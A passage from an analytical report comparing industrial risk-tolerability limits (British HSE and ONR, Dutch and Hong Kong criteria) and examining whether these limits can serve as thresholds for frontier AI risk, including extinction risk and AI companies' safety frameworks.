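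HSE's limits mainly determined how strong a case the operator had to make. HSE expected a detailed calculation if the risk was near the intolerable region, but evidence that the site followed up-to-date good practice could be enough if the risk was broadly acceptable. In the Dutch system, by contrast, a risk just above the limit can close a business.

HSE also did not force companies to make improvements that only societal risk would justify, but asked them to make the cheaper ones voluntarily. A plant could therefore exceed the British limit of one accident in 5,000 years that kills 50 people, and HSE would not force the company to act for that reason alone.

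Full calculations of societal risk were also uncommon, which caused HSE difficulty. Companies were reluctant to pay for them, so HSE gave its staff quick tools for rough estimates. It warned staff to treat the results as an indication of the level of risk, not an absolute value.

### Limits applied to the wrong risk

Companies also set their own risk targets, and often misapply the official limits when they do. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe mistakes they have met as safety consultants. Many occur in layer of protection analysis, a simple method for checking whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen with the existing safeguards. If the estimate exceeds a target, they may add an automatic shutdown system.

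An individual-risk limit covers the combined risk from many accidents, so testing each accident against it separately can miss a breach. HSE's ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to everything that can go wrong at a plant. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk more broadly, as the total from every hazard a person faces at work and at home. Suppose ten different accidents could each kill the same neighbour, and engineers allow each one a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The neighbour's total risk is then 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the ceiling.

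The usual remedy is a rule of thumb that makes the target for each possible accident ten times stricter, assuming a site has about ten of similar importance. If the site has 30, the neighbour could still face three times the permitted risk, and the company might pay for unnecessary protection if there are only three.

Other mistakes make the target too strict. Some engineers divide the individual limit by the number of people exposed, so that 1 in 100,000 for one person becomes 1 in a million for ten, although group size matters only for societal risk. Others apply the individual limit to the chance that an accident kills anyone at all. If six operators take turns at a dangerous post and an accident would kill whoever was on duty, each faces only a sixth of that chance.

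Two firms can cite the same British limits and build very different levels of protection. Stanley and colleagues have seen similar sites use targets orders of magnitude apart, with no clear reason for the difference. They have also found analyses in which several errors happened to cancel out. They don't say how common these mistakes are, and firms that call in consultants may not be typical. But HSE also found in 2009 that companies generally justified their targets poorly.

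### What a rough limit can still do

A limit can improve decisions even when nobody can calculate the risk accurately. The Dutch LPG industry agreed to coat its tankers and replace its hoses while facing a deadline to meet the limit. Those changes made accidents less likely, however accurately analysts had calculated the original risk. The government could also use the limit to choose consistently which stations to close first.

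Some comparisons are also more reliable than the numbers behind them. In the ammonia study, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked a burst road tanker among the least likely accidents. An operator could use such a ranking to decide where to spend money first. But the team that counted separate failures ranked the same accident among the most likely, so the ranking depended on the method.

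Large errors also matter less when a plant is far above the limit. Lauridsen and colleagues invented a dense population around the ammonia store, which made its societal risk very high. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch criterion allowed 10, so every team that made the calculation found the plant in breach.

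The teams also disagreed less about individual risk at greater distances from the plant. Their radius for a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year varied tenfold, but their radius for 1 in a million varied only twofold, from 820 to 1,676 metres. A planner could confidently refuse new homes within 820 metres and allow them beyond 1,676 metres. But in the area between, which covers nearly seven square kilometres, whether a house would meet the Dutch limit depends on which team's calculation the planner uses.

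## Whether the band offers AI an anchor

Researchers who want a limit on the risk from advanced AI often look first at what older industries tolerate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite Britain's nuclear figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year as examples of explicit criteria, without proposing them for AI. An AI industry that put everyone in the world at a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year would exceed the loosest limit that any of these regulators applies to the public. But a risk below that figure is not necessarily tolerable, because a limit on each person's risk does not reflect how many people would die together.

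### The numbers that AI researchers cite

Some AI papers cite figures that look like the band but measure something else. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with four regulated industries. It reports that American nuclear operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also cites the core-damage limit, and recommends that the board of such a project set acceptable levels of risk for its models. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Neither American figure is an individual's risk of death, since a core can melt without killing anyone nearby.

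*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) takes its example from aviation, where American regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For an aircraft flying continuously, that limit equals one failure in about 114,000 years, which is 11 times stricter than the British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit appears 100,000 times stricter if the hourly rate is compared directly with the annual one.

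Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, do use a figure for individual risk. They argue that AI in weapons and critical infrastructure should meet the limits safety engineers already apply, and that AI companies have used talk of an arms race and "existential" risks to justify weaker ones. They quote Starr's recommendation for nuclear power, with an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The quotation also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher.

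Their argument is strongest where AI is one part of a system that regulators already control. If the owner of a chemical store let an AI system operate its valves, the neighbours would be entitled to the same protection as before. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), a press interview, he takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He gives no period for the extinction figure, but according to a podcast summary by Shortform, he asks for less than 1 in 100 million a year.

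Russell is surely right that the limit for extinction should be stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but his result depends heavily on his starting figure for a meltdown, which is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit on core damage. Making the American limit 10 to 100 times stricter would give 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, which is inside the band. He also says that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The same article quotes technology executives who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

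Russell has since told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". This proposal is closer to an FN curve than to the band, since the permitted frequency would depend on how bad the outcome was.

### How "per person" became "per plant-year"

Ziosi and colleagues write that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year" as unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) used the same unit two years earlier. Both papers cite ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020). But ONR's figure is the yearly risk that a person off the site will die from an accident at any of the site's facilities. ONR took the figure from HSE, which also states it per person per year.

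Leaving out the person changes the result, though the slip is understandable because HSE does apply its ceiling to one plant at a time and Americans do measure core damage per reactor-year. Suppose the chemical store exposes each of the 500 people in the hamlet to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of HSE's ceiling. If it killed them one at a time, in separate accidents, somebody would die about once in 200 years, 50 times as often as a limit of one fatal accident in 10,000 plant-years allows. If it killed all 500 at once, each resident would face the same risk, but the accident would happen only once in 100,000 years and the store would easily meet the limit.

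The wrong unit can also make the limit too loose. If a limit of 1 in 10,000 applied per plant-year, a neighbour of a site with ten reactors could face a total risk of 1 in 1,000 each year. ONR's limit for the whole site is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a single facility that just meets its separate targets adds about 1 in 100,000.

Someone who copied the unit into AI policy would probably set a limit per model or per company, without noticing that this leaves the total risk unlimited. For extinction from a single source, this mistake doesn't change the arithmetic, because each person's risk of death equals the chance of the event.

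### What AI developers use instead

AI companies mostly avoid stating how much risk they would accept. They rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds reflect the possibility of harm but often omit outside conditions that affect how likely it is, such as who might misuse the model.

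*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

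These scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its policy suggests. But the wording still matters legally, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and it would be hard to fine a developer for exceeding a limit it hasn't set.

Many developers also consider marginal risk, the extra risk that a new model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" problem, in which every step looks small while the total keeps growing. If companies accepted a 10% increase in risk with each new model, the risk would be nearly 11 times as high after 25 models. Some European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to add no risk, which prevents this drift.

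A fixed outside limit would make such drift visible, which is a good reason to want some kind of anchor. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that regulators set the tolerance and that, until they do, developers state their own in numbers and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. One of its examples is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit cannot be compared with the band until someone estimates how many people the damage would kill.

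Capability thresholds have a reasonable defence, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that other industries offer no single method to copy, and that a chemical spill leads directly to illness, whereas the risks of AI may depend more closely on a model's abilities or knowledge. Some regulators of older hazards also do without probabilities. German planners base safety distances on a standard accident whose frequency they do not estimate. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), allows inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself where it is high or where they know little about the risk.

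In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Nuclear analysts assume they can list most of the ways a reactor may fail before they assign probabilities. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, where nobody can yet make such a list. Even for a single ammonia store, expert teams' estimates of accident frequency differed by a factor of 10 to 100 for most accidents.

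Some AI risks are easier to measure than others. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, think cyberattacks are a good place to start, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and provide data. They see no similar way yet to measure the risk of losing human control over AI, because the possible outcomes vary too much. An individual-risk limit may therefore become usable first for the more familiar harms and last for loss of control, which worries people most.

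### A test that AI could fail

The British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year is most useful for ruling out risks. None of the regimes compared lets a plant impose a higher risk than that on a member of the public, and most are much stricter. If AI exposed every person to a higher risk, that risk would be intolerable in Britain, and more clearly so in the Netherlands or Hong Kong. This argument holds whether or not regulators agree on what is tolerable, because even the most permissive of them would normally refuse such a risk.

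The ceiling has also had public scrutiny, which a number chosen inside an AI company would lack. Regulators kept it after public consultation and the Hinkley Point inquiry, whose inspector wanted a stricter figure, and ONR's 2026 draft keeps both ends of the band.

If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk from it equals the chance that it happens. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore allows about a 1% chance of extinction per century:

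1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1%

Many AI researchers' estimates are higher than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If the 5% risk fell within one century, it would average about 1 in 2,000 a year, or five times the ceiling. The average would be below the ceiling only if the risk were spread over more than 500 years.

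These are opinions, not calculated risks, and the question set no time limit and covered outcomes that people might survive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-10 chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. That is true, but people who put the chance from AI at 1 in 1,000 this century can apply the ceiling and find that AI falls below it. The ceiling can't settle which estimate is right, but to meet it, defenders of AI would have to show that the risk is well under 1% a century.

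Averaging over long periods could make the ceiling too easy to meet. Suppose AI carried a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years and none afterwards. Averaged over 1,000 years, that risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is at the ceiling. ONR tells its inspectors that a safety case should not rely solely on averaging risk over a longer period, and that a short period of danger needs its own justification. Under the same principle, AI developers would have to justify the risk in the years when they expect it to be highest.

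### Benefits, and who bears the risk

A more serious objection is that AI could also save lives. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. If AI reduced that by 1%, it would remove as much risk from the average person as the ceiling allows it to add.

The British ceiling does not normally allow this trade. But HSE designed it for people who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a power station that supplies a whole region. It protects those few households from being put in too much danger so that everyone else can have cheap electricity. AI could endanger everyone and benefit nearly everyone, so fairness is a weaker reason to apply the ceiling to it.

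That could justify a looser limit for ordinary accidents involving AI, if the people at risk actually shared the benefits. It is a poor argument for accepting a higher risk of extinction. Better medicine prevents some deaths each year, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent all future lives. HSE listed the fear of irreversible harm to future generations among the concerns that regulators had no agreed way to weight. Caputo and colleagues want regulators to consider the benefits of AI, but say nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them with the risks.

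HSE also never had to justify applying its ceiling to a whole population. If 10,000 people near a plant each faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year, one of them would die each year on average. If all 8.2 billion people in the world faced that risk, an average of 820,000 would die each year. HSE welcomed others following its approach, provided they took account of the different context, and a risk to everyone in the world is very different from a risk to people near a plant.

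### One model, one company or the whole industry

A limit on the risk from one source requires a definition of the source. For societal risk, HSE defines it as all the chemical units that one company controls in one place, or a whole pipeline or railway line that carries dangerous goods. By analogy, an AI company would count as one source, however many models it ran.

That would still leave the total too high, because everyone is exposed to the risk from every AI developer, whereas few people live near a dozen chemical plants. The table assumes that any of the 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues could cause extinction independently of the others, and that each source poses exactly as much risk as its limit allows.

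| What counts as one source | Limit for each source, per year | Total per year | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | 1 in 10,000, shared by everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Each of 12 companies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 830 | 11% |
| Each of 60 models, five per company | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 170 | 45% |

Only the first row keeps each person's total risk from AI within the British ceiling. Caputo and colleagues make the same point without numbers, noting that society accepts risk "from all companies collectively" while most discussion is about one company at a time.

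A limit for the whole industry would be hard to administer. With equal shares, each of the 12 companies could impose a risk of 1 in 120,000 a year, and a new competitor would reduce everyone's share. ONR can divide a nuclear site's allowance between facilities because one operator is usually responsible for the site. No one is responsible for the AI industry as a whole, and one company's system could make another's more dangerous. Dutch ministers once set a maximum for the combined risk from all industrial installations, but their successors dropped it because they thought it too hard to enforce.

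### When everyone could die at once

The largest gap in the band is that it ignores how many people die together. HSE covers that with its separate limit of one accident killing 50 or more people in 5,000 years. Analysts can extend this limit to larger accidents along an FN line with a slope of −1, or α = 1:

permitted frequency = (50 × 1/5,000) ÷ N = 0.01/N

For N = 8.2 billion, the result is about 1.2 in a trillion a year, or once in 820 billion years. The individual ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 82 million times as high.

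The figure of 1.2 in a trillion is unsuitable as a limit. HSE says its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criteria come from a political decision about Canvey Island, where the accidents considered would have killed hundreds of people. Extending the line to all of humanity means multiplying the death toll by more than 160 million.

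The choice of slope greatly affects the result when extrapolating this far. The Dutch criterion for chemical plants has a slope of −2 and is 500 times stricter than HSE's for 50 deaths. For extinction, it would be 82 billion times stricter. A slope of −1 also keeps the average number of deaths constant, so it allows a technology used all over the world about one death a century, the same as one factory.

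No analyst could show that a system met such a limit, either, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far greater than 1 in a trillion. Australian dam engineers faced a milder version of this problem and stopped tightening their limit at the lowest risk they thought anyone could assure.

A safer approach is to assume only that a regulator would not allow a worse disaster more often than a lesser one. ONR's basic level for all accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site. Hong Kong's cut-off for accidents that kill more than 1,000 is 1 in a billion a year. Anyone who accepts one of those limits should accept a limit at least as strict for extinction.

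| Criterion | How it is applied to extinction | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE ceiling for one person | Unchanged | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| ONR level for 100 or more deaths | Unchanged | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Hong Kong cut-off at 1,000 deaths | Unchanged | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| HSE limit for 50 or more deaths | Extended with a slope of −1 | 1.2 in a trillion | 1 in 8 billion |

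The limits in the second and third rows still come from local sites and are 10,000 times apart, so they don't establish the right limit for AI. But both are stricter than the ceiling, by factors of 10 and 100,000 respectively. On HSE's line, an accident expected once in 10,000 years may kill no more than 100 people. Showing that AI met the individual ceiling would therefore tell a developer very little about whether regulators would tolerate the risk of a catastrophe. Russell's stricter figure for extinction is the same as Hong Kong's cut-off, although he reached it by reasoning from nuclear meltdowns.

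Nuclear regulation has another rule that may suit extinction risk better than any of these numbers. Under ONR's 2026 draft, operators must show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactivity. This means showing either that such an accident is physically impossible or that the design makes it extremely unlikely, "with a high degree of confidence". A low calculated probability is not enough. The operator must also explain which safety measures would prevent the accident. AI developers could not currently meet this standard for much more advanced systems. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* says that gaps in scientific understanding rule out full safety cases for such systems.

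### Does it matter that regulators copied the figures?

If the band is a genuine consensus, it doesn't matter that regulators copied each other's figures, because the figures reflect how much imposed risk people will tolerate. An AI regulator could then reasonably start from both ends of the band. Treating 1 in a million a year as the limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. But the consensus would cover only the risk to one person from a nearby site. Britain and the Netherlands, the two countries at the centre of it, have never agreed about accidents that kill many people.

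If one or two regulators chose the figures and the rest copied them, the number of countries using the band is little reason to apply it to AI. The case for applying it would then depend on the original regulators' reasons. HSE reached its ceiling by dividing a limit for workers by ten, which is weak support for deciding how much risk companies may impose on the whole world.

On this view, the regulator should find out what people will tolerate from AI in particular. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected or inferring their preferences from their behaviour. Inferring preferences from behaviour is Starr's method, and it has the same weaknesses here. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to decide and technical experts only to estimate the risk. Neither approach has yet produced a number. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) say in *Survey on thresholds for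 advanced AI systems* that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

If regulators agree less than they appear to, the main danger is that AI companies will quote their figures selectively. A company could call 1 in 10,000 a year an international standard, although most countries hold chemical plants to a much lower limit. It could also call 1 in a million "broadly acceptable", although the Dutch treat that figure as the highest risk a plant may impose. Before setting a limit for AI, a regulator would have to specify whose risk it covers, from which source and over what period, and whether a company that exceeds it must stop.

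The argument from the ceiling works on all three views because it uses the loosest limit, and regulators with stricter limits would only refuse sooner. Copying matters much more to someone who wants to use the band to show that AI is safe enough. That person needs a figure that is right for AI, and twenty regulators who copied theirs from a rule about nuclear stations can't provide one.
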